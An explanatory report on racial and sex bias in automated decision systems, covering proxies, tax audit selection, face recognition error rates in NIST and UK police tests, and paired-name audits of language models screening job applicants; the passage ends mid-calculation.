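# Bias and racial profiling in automated decision systems: documented cases and their causes in training data

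## How an automated system reaches a decision, and when that decision is biased

An automated decision system is a computer program that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score, match or ranking that someone else acts on. Police forces use such programs to match faces, employers to rank applicants, banks to judge credit, courts to estimate the risk of a new offence, and tax and border authorities to choose whom to check. Researchers have found that the results of many of these programs differ by race and sex. Programs sometimes absorb human prejudice from the data they learn from, and this is a common explanation for the differences. However, Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that the phrase "biased data" covers too many separate faults to guide a repair. They identify six sources of harm, which arise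 at different stages from collecting the data to using the result.

### From past records to a search

An imaginary customs office at a ferry port wants to find travellers carrying undeclared goods. It has records of several years of arrivals. Each record lists facts the office knew before the ferry docked, such as the route, home postcode, payment method and number of earlier trips, followed by the result, either "goods found" or "nothing found". These records are the training data, the examples from which an automated system learns its rule. Engineers call the facts features and the recorded result the label.

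During training, the program searches for a rule that turns the features into a number. It starts with an arbitrary rule, compares its output with the labels, and keeps adjusting it until further changes barely reduce the errors. The finished rule, or model, gives each new traveller a score, here from 0 to 100. A manager sets a threshold, say 60, and the system flags everyone who scores above it. An officer sees the flag and decides whether to open the traveller's bags.

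Face recognition works in much the same way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how training raises the similarity score for two photographs of the same person and lowers it for photographs of different people. The system then reports a match when a new pair scores above a threshold.

The customs office wants to know who carries goods, but its label records only whether officers found them. A traveller whom nobody searched is therefore recorded as "nothing found", whatever was in the suitcase.

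### How often a flag is right

Suppose that on one day officers search all 1,000 arriving travellers, flagged or not, so that the office knows the truth about each.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying undeclared goods | 16 | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Carrying none | 49 (false positives) | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a wrong flag, and a false negative is a true case that the system misses. The false positive rate is 49 of the 980 innocent travellers, or 5%. The false negative rate is 4 of the 20 carriers, or 20%. The base rate, the share of travellers who carry goods, is 2%.

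An officer who hears that the system catches 80% of carriers and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else may well assume that a flagged traveller is probably guilty. In fact only 16 of the 65 flagged people are, about one in four. The general calculation is

chance that a flag is right = (0.80 × 0.02) ÷ (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.25.

Innocent travellers outnumber carriers 49 to 1, so the system flags more innocent people than carriers, even though it flags most carriers and only a small share of innocent travellers. If the base rate were 10% and the error rates stayed the same, the system would flag 80 carriers and 45 innocent people, and 64% of its flags would be right. To judge how far to trust a flag, an officer therefore needs both the supplier's error rates and an estimate of the base rate where the system is used.

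### Direct use, proxies and unequal error

People use the word "bias" for at least three different things, and a system can have one of them without the others.

Bias is most obvious when a system uses ethnicity directly, for example if the customs records include ethnicity and the rule adds points for it. In US law this is disparate treatment. Disparate impact is when a procedure that looks neutral produces worse outcomes for one group. In European law, the terms are direct and indirect discrimination.

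A system can still discriminate by ethnicity after the ethnicity column is deleted, because other columns can carry the same information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose system never receives skin colour but learns that people from one postcode often defaulted. If that postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing loans there harms people of that origin. A recorded fact that carries information about another in this way is called a proxy.

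The strength of a proxy can be measured by how much it shifts the odds that someone belongs to a group. If 40% of a postcode's residents belong to an ethnic group that makes up 10% of the country, knowing the postcode raises the odds of membership from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of six. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes treating a feature as a proxy when any of its values shifts the odds by more than a chosen factor. A test that instead required 95% certainty of membership would hardly ever catch a proxy for a small minority, because the shift needed depends on the base rate. A feature would have to multiply the odds by 19 for a group that is half the population, and by about 614 for a group that is 3% of it.

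Columns that are each a weak proxy for sex or ethnicity can also reveal it when combined. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained models to predict sex or ethnicity from the remaining columns of datasets common in fairness research. They scored each model by how often it ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for sex was 0.93 on a dataset about income, and the score for ethnicity was 0.98 on one about local crime rates. On a dataset about reoffending it was only 0.69, so how well a system can infer these traits depends a good deal on what the records contain.

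A company can deliberately choose a proxy to hide discrimination, but *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) says that accidental proxy discrimination is probably more common, and that European law can usually treat it as indirect discrimination. In US lending, however, Sharma observes that the use of proxies in a model may also be challenged as disparate treatment.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, does not collect taxpayers' race. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated race from names and neighbourhoods and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Much of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, whose returns are selected for audit largely automatically. To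 find out why, Elzayn and colleagues simulated other selection rules on nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. Rules designed to find wrongly claimed credits, the aim the IRS publicly reports for its main programme of this kind, selected Black claimants more often than other claimants, while rules designed to find the largest total of unreported tax selected them less often.

The difference arose because Black and other claimants tended to make different errors. The claimants who hid the most tax tended to have business income and were disproportionately not Black, but wrongly claimed credits were only part of what they hid. Returns from Black claimants more often appeared to break the rules on claiming children. Much of the disparity therefore came from a policy choice about what to look for. The system had no racial information, and the disparity could arise without prejudiced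 records.

The remaining sense of "bias" is unequal error. The Federation of American Scientists calls a face recognition system biased against a group if it makes more errors on that group than on the general population. An overall error rate can hide this gap. Here are the same 1,000 ferry passengers, now divided into two ethnic groups with the same base rate.

| | Larger group (800 people) | Smaller group (200 people) |
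|---|---|---|
| Carriers flagged | 13 of 16 | 3 of 4 |
| Innocent people flagged | 28 of 784 (3.6%) | 21 of 196 (10.7%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 13 of 41 (32%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |

An innocent member of the smaller group is three times as likely to be searched as an innocent member of the larger group, and only one in eight flags on people in the smaller group is correct. A difference in flag rates alone would be weaker evidence of bias, because a system with identical error rates for both groups would still flag one more often if their base rates differed.

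### Faults in the training data

The first fault is a shortage of examples. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She adds photographs of women until there are as many as there are of men, and the gap shrinks. A colleague tries the same remedy on a system that rates job candidates, but it doesn't help. His labels are ratings by human assessors who marked women down, and adding more of their ratings repeats the same bias.

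Ceccon and colleagues tested how much each fault matters by deliberately damaging training data and measuring the results on undamaged records. They mainly measured the gap between groups in how often people who merit the favourable result receive it. Removing the disadvantaged group from training altogether significantly widened this gap in only two of eight comparisons across seven datasets, and narrowed it in one. Falsifying labels did far more harm. When the researchers changed a fifth of the favourable labels for women in the income dataset to unfavourable, the gap grew from 8 to 21 percentage points. Changing all these labels widened it to 55 points.

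The damage depended on how well other columns served as proxies for ethnicity, because a model that cannot tell two groups apart cannot confine its errors to one of them. In the two datasets with the weakest proxies, even the maximum falsification made no significant difference to the gap.

These results are evidence against blaming every disparity on missing examples, but they do not apply to every task. None of the seven datasets involved matching faces, where a system has to learn what distinguishes members of the same group and may fail if it has seen few of them. The Federation of American Scientists cites findings that Western systems did better on white faces and East Asian systems did better on East Asian faces. It thinks the make-up of the training data probably explains the difference.

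Training data can have prejudiced content without containing insults or hostile ratings. At the port, for example, 20 in every 1,000 travellers in each of two groups might carry goods. If officers searched 10% of one group and 30% of the other for years, choosing at random within each, they would find 2 carriers per 1,000 travellers in the first group and 6 in the second. They would record everyone else, including people they never searched, as "nothing found", so the second group would look three times as risky. A model with a good proxy for group membership would reproduce that difference. If its flags then sent officers back to the same people, the next batch of records would seem to confirm the pattern. The random audits in the tax study matter because nobody was chosen for them on suspicion.

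Text and pictures can carry prejudice too, without any official label, and systems that learn from large collections of them may take it up.

The case is harder when the data accurately record an unequal world. In 2018, women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should return that proportion. Better sampling and more careful labels would only reproduce the figure more exactly. Someone still has to decide whether the system should reflect it, which cannot be determined from statistics.

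### The threshold and the staff

Two further causes of bias arise after training. One is the choice of threshold. Raising it reduces false positives and increases false negatives, and the effect can differ between groups. Suppose the port raises its threshold until only 12 innocent people remain flagged, 3 from the larger group and 9 from the smaller. The gap between the groups' false positive rates falls from about 7 percentage points to about 4, while the ratio between them rises from 3 to 12. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes the gap (the absolute difference) from the ratio (the relative difference) because they can move in opposite directions as a system improves. For someone unlocking a phone, the absolute difference may be all that matters. However, a high ratio in easy conditions can be a sign of a large absolute gap in hard ones, such as police searches with poor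 photographs.

Staff can add their own bias or pass on the system's. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose applicants for interview, with and without recommendations from a simulated AI system. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants picked equally qualified white and non-white men at equal rates when they had no recommendation or a neutral one. When the recommendations were biased, participants tended to favour the same group as the system, whichever group that was. Under severe bias they followed the system about 90% of the time. The participants were online volunteers judging invented CVs, so the figure may not hold for professional recruiters, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that a human check removes bias by itself.

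Managers also choose where a system operates. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition mainly in stores in non-white neighbourhoods. This exposed customers there to more of its errors, even if the error rate per face was the same for every race.

### Racial profiling

International human rights law has no universal definition of racial profiling. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination's *General recommendation No. 36 (2020) on preventing and combating racial profiling* adopts a strict one. Police engage in racial profiling if they rely "to any degree" on a person's race, skin colour, ancestry, or ethnic or national background when they choose whom to investigate or judge whether someone is involved in crime, even if race is not the only or main reason. The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, a Council of Europe body, defines profiling as the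 use of such grounds by police "with no objective and reasonable justification", which leaves an authority room to argue that it had one.

Dutch border police profiled airport passengers without an automated system when they stopped them partly for their apparent ethnicity. Such profiling may come from an officer's own attitudes or from agency policy. An automated system can also profile people if its designers give it ethnicity or nationality as a feature. It is less clear whether using a proxy such as a postcode counts as profiling, because the definition refers to relying on race. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination nevertheless lists postcodes of segregated areas among the ways bias enters police systems, along with protected characteristics, data biased against a group, and poor-quality data. Unequal error rates are a separate problem. If a face-matching system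 mistakes one Black person for another more often than it does with white people, police may pursue the wrong person even though nobody selected a suspect by race.

An evaluator can start by comparing a system's outcomes and error rates between groups, which often requires no access to the program. The next step is to check how closely the label, which is what the system learned to predict, matches what its owner wants to know. It is worth tracing a disparity to missing examples, prejudiced records, proxies or the threshold only after these two checks. The evaluator then observes what staff do with the output. Correction comes last, followed by a new test on the same measures, because fixing the wrong fault can leave the disparity unchanged.

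## Comparing error rates: face recognition in police searches

Police mostly use face recognition for identification, which means searching for one face among many stored faces. An officer may want to know whether a person in a shop camera still has been in custody before, or may point a camera at a street and wait for an alert when a wanted person walks past. Unlocking a phone is a simpler task called verification, in which the phone compares one face with one claimed identity. Error rates are easier to compare between groups in face recognition than in most automated systems, because a tester who recruits volunteers knows who is in every photograph. By contrast, customs officers who choose which suitcases to search never learn what was in the ones they left shut.

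### From a face to a list of candidates

Patrick Grother tests face recognition algorithms at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) describes the steps in the process. The software finds the face in a photograph and aligns it. A neural network then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers representing the face. The software compares two templates to produce the similarity score, which it checks against the threshold.

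Each developer uses its own scale for similarity scores, which are not probabilities. Grother gave several algorithms two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Idemia's algorithm produced a score of 6,803.72 and Paravision's produced 0.4118, and both were strong matches. A threshold is therefore meaningless without the algorithm's name and version.

The simplest way to search a face database is to compare the probe image, the photograph submitted for the search, with every stored face and sort the results by similarity score. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) distinguishes two ways of using this list. Investigators have traditionally asked for a fixed number of top candidates, whatever their scores. If the person in the probe image is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, and a human has to rule them all out. The alternative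 is to set a minimum score, or threshold, so that the system returns only faces that meet it and often returns none.

The size of the database matters too. Suppose that a comparison of two different people has a probability *m* of producing a false match, and that the database holds *N* faces. If the comparisons are independent, then

chance of at least one false positive in a search = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*N* ≈ *N* × *m*, when *N* × *m* is small.

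Grother gives the example of a casino with photographs of 500 known cheats and an algorithm that makes one false match per million comparisons. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alert, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false alerts. A database ten times as large would produce about ten times as many. With some search algorithms, however, the false positive rate stays roughly constant as the database grows.

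### How to measure errors by group

Testers need two sets of searches. In one, the person in the probe image is not in the database, and the false positive rate is the share of searches that return anyone at or above the threshold. In the other, the person is in the database, and the false negative rate is the share of searches that fail to return them, while the hit rate is the share that succeed. Testers calculate these rates for each group at the same threshold, because a system in use usually cannot change its threshold according to who is in the photograph.

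Both rates are necessary because they can reveal different faults. If an algorithm gives one group higher scores for true and false pairs alike, that group will have more false positives and fewer false negatives. If it gives the group's false pairs higher scores and its true pairs lower ones, the group will have more of both errors, because the algorithm is worse at telling its members apart.

False negatives and false positives also have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives depend heavily on photography. The system can miss a true match when there is too little light on dark skin or too much on fair skin, or when the camera is at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. False positives vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent, possibly because the training data contain too few faces from some groups.

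### *Gender Shades* and the NIST tests

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, probably the best-known study of bias in face software. They tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The worst program misclassified roughly one in three women with darker skin, while none misclassified more than 1% of men with lighter skin. These programs don't compare one face with another, as a police search does. A program could misjudge a woman's sex and still recognise her in a second photograph, so the study's error rates don't measure how often police searches fail. NIST lists confusing face analysis with face recognition among the common faults in coverage of the subject.

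NIST tested face matching in 2019, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. NIST knew of no earlier study of demographic effects in one-to-many searches. The study covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. False matches were more common among women, East Asian and African people, the old and the very young, but results varied widely between algorithms.

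*The Critics Were Wrong*, a report by the US technology think tank ITIF, drew a more favourable conclusion from the same data. It pointed out that some highly accurate algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups when searching a database, and that most algorithms missed Black men less often than white men. These results are compatible with the large disparities that critics cited, because the two concern different algorithms or different errors. An average over 189 algorithms is little help in judging the one that a police force buys.

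NIST still runs these tests. Its current search test compares 858,098 probe images with 727,975 stored border photographs of about 350,000 people. NIST groups people by region of birth because it lacks detailed records of ethnicity. For each algorithm, it sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women produce false positives. In the most uneven of its published examples, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, which would be about 40%. In another comparison, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. In the most even example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

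These ratios partly reflect the size of each group in the database. It contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and a larger group offers more chances of a false match. Dividing each rate by the size of its group, as NIST does to estimate the risk per comparison, reduces the ratio of 200 to about 60 and raises the ratio of 19 to about 50.

Age adds to the differences. Grother reports results for a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics, with the threshold set to give about one false match per 33,000 comparisons overall. The false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, consistent with the earlier findings on East Asian systems.

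NIST found large differences in false positives even with good photographs, so it argues that poor image quality is not needed to explain them. Critics have objected that these photographs are much better than those in real use. Bad photographs may widen or narrow the differences, depending on the algorithm, so a police force that searches with blurred stills can't assume that its own disparity matches the published one. Overall, NIST concludes that leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still make more errors for some groups than for others, with much larger differences in false positives than in false negatives. Some developers have reduced the differences since 2019.

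### The Police National Database test

The UK's Police National Database includes about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Police run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The searches use an algorithm made by the company Cognitec. The Home Office commissioned an independent test of the algorithm, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results.

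The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. They included 168 white, 111 Black and 98 Asian people. Photographers took pictures in the style of custody photographs, with a smartphone and with an ordinary camera, and the volunteers took selfies. The laboratory searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 of each sex in each of the three ethnic groups. It ran 3,513 searches in which another picture of the volunteer was in the database and 3,914 in which none was.

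With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people in the database. Differences between groups appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold. The table converts the laboratory's percentages into results per 10,000 searches. A wrong result is a search that returns a candidate when the person sought is not in the database. A missed match is a search that fails to return someone who is in the database.

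| Person searched for | Wrong results at 0.8 | Missed matches at 0.8 | Wrong results at 0.9 | Missed matches at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | 130 | 0 | 870 |
| Asian | 400 | 60 | 0 | 210 |
| Black | 550 | 80 | 0 | 1,310 |
| Black women | 990 | 60 | 0 | 990 |
| Black men | 40 | 110 | 0 | 1,700 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Most of the false positives among Black volunteers involved women, whose rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive in the test, but it also cut the overall hit rate from 99.0% to 91.9%, with the largest drop among Black men.

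The results show both patterns of unequal scoring. Asian volunteers had more false positives than white volunteers at a threshold of 0.8 and fewer missed matches at 0.9, as one would expect if their scores were generally higher. Black volunteers as a whole had more of both errors than white volunteers. Moving a single threshold can reduce one of their disadvantages only by increasing the other.

As at the ferry port, the reliability of a result also depends on the base rate, here the share of searches that are for people in the database. If that share were a tenth, 10,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.8 would return the right person about 990 times and only the wrong person about 890 times. Nearly half of the searches that returned anyone would therefore be wrong, compared with under 1% for white people. If half of the people searched for were in the database, the figure for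 Black women would fall to about 9%.

The Home Office described the disparity as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". It also reported that, at the setting police use, the algorithm finds a true match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, hit rates that high occurred at thresholds of about 0.8 and below. At 0.7, the hit rate was 99.8%, but 32.6% of searches for people not in the database wrongly returned a match. That rate was 71.6% for Black women and 8.4% for white men. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm, but in November 2026 police inspectors were still reporting that the algorithm more often wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

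### How far 401 volunteers can settle the matter

The National Physical Laboratory reports a false positive rate of 5.5% for Black volunteers, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and 9.9% for Black women, with a standard error of 2.6 points. The standard error indicates how much an estimate would typically vary if the test were repeated with different volunteers. A common rough range is two standard errors either side of the estimate, which for Black women is about 4.7% to 15.1%. Even with this uncertainty, chance is a poor explanation for the difference from white volunteers. The difference between Black and Asian volunteers was not statistically significant.

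The uncertainty is larger than expected from the number of searches, because each volunteer supplied about ten of them. Someone who closely resembles a person in the database will tend to cause false positives repeatedly. If every search had been independent, the standard error for Black volunteers would have been about half as large. The number of volunteers limits the precision, and only 60 were Black women.

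The false positive rate for Black people is nearly 140 times the rate for white people (5.5% against 0.04%), but this ratio is imprecise because the white rate has a standard error as large as the rate itself. That happens when all the errors come from one volunteer. One more white volunteer with a similar error would halve the ratio but barely change the absolute difference of about 5.5 percentage points.

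The zeros at the 0.9 threshold also need to be interpreted carefully. About 600 of the searches without a true match were for Black women, and none produced a false positive, but a true rate as high as 50 in 10,000 could also produce that result. The real database is about 100 times as large as the test database and has a different mix of people. If the algorithm compares the probe with each stored face separately, the same threshold would produce many more false positives in police use. Most of the volunteers' photographs were good, whereas officers often have only poor ones. Grother has found that very low-resolution images can raise the scores of pairs of different people. The test is strong evidence that the algorithm treats groups unequally, but weaker evidence of how many errors police should expect.

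### Who is searched for, and who is at risk

A false positive harms the person whose stored photograph wrongly appears on the candidate list and who may become a suspect. This person usually, but not always, belongs to the same demographic group as the person the police are looking for, because most wrong candidates resemble the probe image in sex and ethnicity.

The number of wrong candidates from each group depends on whom police search for, whose photographs they store, and how often the algorithm confuses members of the groups. NIST illustrates this with a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and an algorithm that confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. For simplicity, the example assumes the algorithm never confuses a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the database produces 0.2 false matches on average (20,000 ÷ 100,000), and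 a search for a man who is not in it produces 0.008. In 1,000 such searches for each sex, the system would produce about 200 false matches with women and eight with men, even though four-fifths of the stored faces are men's.

The National Physical Laboratory used its own data to calculate which groups the top wrong candidates would come from at a threshold of 0.7, given two different mixes of probe images. The first mix had equal numbers of searches for each group, and the second had searches in proportion to police arrests in England and Wales.

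| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top wrong candidates, equal searches | Share of top wrong candidates, searches in proportion to arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1% | 37% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Asian women | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| White women | 13% | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 4% | 29% |

Changing the mix of people searched for moved white men from the group least often at risk to the group most often at risk. It also cut the chance that a search for someone not in the database returned anyone, from 34% to 13%. The laboratory concluded that who is searched for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias does. On its figures, that is correct for the number of people from each group who end up on candidate lists, but changing the mix does not remove the algorithm's bias. In the arrest scenario, Black women are 1% of the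 people searched for and 9% of the top wrong candidates. The corresponding figures are 7% and 27% for Asian men, and 69% and 29% for white men.

Arrest numbers are also a doubtful standard of fairness. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, its members will appear more often in both the searches and the stored photographs. An algorithm with the same error rates for every group would still put more of them on candidate lists. Evaluators will miss this source of unequal risk if they check only error rates by group, and they cannot distinguish it from a fault in the algorithm by looking only at candidate lists.

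### Live cameras and small numbers of false alerts

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watch list, the stored faces of people the police are looking for. A false alert usually puts the passer-by at immediate risk, because an officer may stop them. It can also harm the person on the watch list, if the system wrongly records that they were there.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (March 2026) reports a test of the live system that Essex Police uses. The test reused video from 2022 in which 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, most of them ten times each. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the system recognised volunteers on the watch list 89% of the time. With a watch list of 180,000 faces, 0.17% of passes by people who were not on it caused a false alert. Police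 use much shorter lists, so the laboratory scaled this rate down to about 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000 faces and 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800. At the 1 in 5,700 rate, the roughly 35,000 people who passed the Oxford Street cameras on one of the filming days would have set off about six false alerts.

The laboratory called the system equitable at 55 because it found no statistically significant difference between groups. For false positives, that conclusion rests on only seven false alerts, all from three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. A system with a substantial disparity could easily produce the same result. Under the same criteria, the laboratory would have been even more likely to call the system equitable after a smaller test.

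Lower thresholds produce enough errors to compare. At a threshold of 45, the National Physical Laboratory counted 48 false alerts from 27 people, and the rate was 3.5% for Black volunteers and 0.1% for white volunteers. The difference was still statistically significant at 50. At 55, the rate was 0.5% for Black volunteers and zero for white volunteers. The higher threshold seems more likely to make a real disparity rare than to eliminate it.

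The laboratory judged a significant difference between groups to be unimportant if even the worst-affected group had fewer than one false alert per 1,000 passers-by, a limit suggested in national police guidance. At a threshold of 50, the expected rate for Black women is about 1 in 375 with a watch list of 18,000, which fails this test, and about 1 in 3,700 with a list of 1,800, which passes. The algorithm's relative treatment of Black and white women is the same in both cases. A police force can therefore make a passing system fail by adding names to its watch list, without changing the software.

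### The Essex study: a disparity in correct matches

Essex Police also commissioned a study from the University of Cambridge and paused its live cameras after receiving the results. The researchers had 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford during real deployments. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system correctly identified about half of those on the watch list. It was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than participants from other ethnic groups, and more likely to identify men than women. The Daily Perspective's *Algorithm Bias Halts Essex Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) puts the difference for Black participants at 27%. Since the system identified about half of the participants overall and a quarter of the sample was Black, that would mean hit rates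 of roughly 59% for Black participants and 47% for others.

False positives were very rare, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black. If each error had been equally likely to fall on any participant, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. The Cambridge researchers described the result as unlikely to be due to chance alone. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) nevertheless states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. Six errors are too few to establish a disparity, but they are some evidence of one, and the laboratory's results at lower thresholds showed a disparity in the same direction.

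The National Physical Laboratory's hit rates also differ in the same direction as Cambridge's. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory recorded 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, the highest and lowest of six groups. Its test across all six found no significant variation. The gap between these two groups is about three standard errors, but picking the extremes after seeing the results exaggerates its significance. Conditions may explain part of the gap, because more Black volunteers attended on the day the system performed best, when the hit rate at Piccadilly Circus was 93%, compared with 84% on the worst day in Oxford Street. The much lower hit rate in Chelmsford also suggests that results from one street may not hold in another.

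A higher rate of correct matches can disadvantage Black people, even though everyone correctly identified was on the police's list and missing more Black suspects would not help the victims of crime. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes the cameras in Essex is more likely to be identified if they are Black. On the rough figures above, if 100 Black and 100 other wanted people walked past, the police would receive alerts for 59 and 47 of them respectively. Two people whom the police want equally would therefore face unequal chances of arrest because of their ethnicity. Arrest records would then overstate the share of Black people among those wanted, just as unequal searches distorted the ferry port's records.

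The disparity in correct matches may also have the same cause as a disparity in false positives. If Black people generally receive higher scores, the system will recognise more of those on the watch list and wrongly match more of those who are not. The Corsight results fit this pattern. According to Wilding and Booth, one possible reason for the Essex result is too much training on Black faces, so training data could produce unequal scores by including too many examples of a group as well as too few.

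Essex Police notes that a lower threshold may reduce the disparity in correct matches. In the National Physical Laboratory's data, lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 narrowed the gap in correct match rates between Black and white men from 8 percentage points to 5. With the full list of 180,000 faces, the same change raised the false positive rate for Black volunteers from 0.5% to 3.5%. Lowering the threshold to identify wanted people more equally therefore puts more innocent Black people at risk of being stopped.

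Essex Police decided to resume live facial recognition at a threshold of 55, after its supplier had worked on the software and an adviser had compared the two studies. The force had a weaker basis for its earlier threshold. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that the force had promised to use "0.6 or above" to equalise false positives, a figure from tests of another company's algorithm.

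The force also says that data from its earlier deployments show no disparity after an alert, a stop or an arrest. It cannot rebut the Cambridge finding with these data, because they leave out wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert. The results since the cameras returned have the same gap. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches* reports 173 alerts from 353,000 attempted matches. Nobody knows how many people on the watch list the system missed, or their ethnicity, and Essex Police does not routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watch lists. To measure missed matches, a force has to put known volunteers on a list, send them past the cameras and count how many the system fails to recognise, as the Cambridge researchers did.

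## Changing only the name: language models that screen job applicants

Amazon tried to automate the first reading of job applications several years before employers could use chatbots for it. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in 2018 that a team at the company had started work in 2014 on software that rated applicants from one to five stars. The software learned from CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers edited the program to treat these terms neutrally, but they could not rule out that it would find other proxies for sex. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

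Dastin's account came from unnamed people who knew the project, and Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case is evidence that software can pick up bias from past applications, but not that anyone was denied a job because of it. The small number of women in the records probably wasn't the only cause of the bias. A rare word should lower a score only if the records link it with applicants who did badly, which suggests that the way the records measured success also contributed.

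Amazon's engineers could identify the words that caused the problem. That is much harder with a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce language. An employer can give such a model a vacancy and a CV and ask whether to interview the applicant, without training it on any hiring records. Researchers therefore mostly test these models from outside, by changing one detail of an application and checking whether the answer changes.

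### The paired audit

Economists developed this test for human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study in which they sent invented CVs to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. Some CVs had names far more common among white Americans (White-coded names), and others had names far more common among Black Americans (Black-coded names). CVs with White-coded names received 50% more callbacks, meaning replies that take the application further. Gao, Jiang and Yan point out in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) that this was a gap of only about 3.2 percentage points, because the callback rate for Black-coded names was about 6.5%.

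Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Gao and colleagues give the gap in that experiment as 1.6 points, after adjusting for employer and occupation. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2.1-point drop in the contact rate for distinctively Black names. Comparisons between a model and "the human gap" therefore depend on which figure is used.

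Researchers can test a language model with two CVs that are identical apart from the name, because the model can receive each one in a separate request with no record of the other. A human recruiter would notice the duplicate, so researchers who test human employers assign names at random to similar CVs and compare averages over thousands of applications.

Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four candidates for each, giving every candidate an education, work history, age and sex. They made two copies of each candidate, one with a White-coded name and one with a Black-coded name, which produced 24,024 pairs. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should advance to a telephone interview. They set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice,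 to zero. They then counted the pairs in which the two copies received different answers.

### Reworking the 2.12 points

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the same answer to both copies in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it advanced only the candidate with the White-coded name, and in 443 only the one with the Black-coded name. Pairs with matching answers add equally to both groups' callback rates, so they cancel out:

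gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 510 ÷ 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test estimates how easily luck could produce such an uneven split. If names made no systematic difference, each of the 1,396 pairs with different answers would be as likely to favour one group as the other, like a coin toss, and each group would win about 698. Writing *b* and *c* for the two counts, the test calculates

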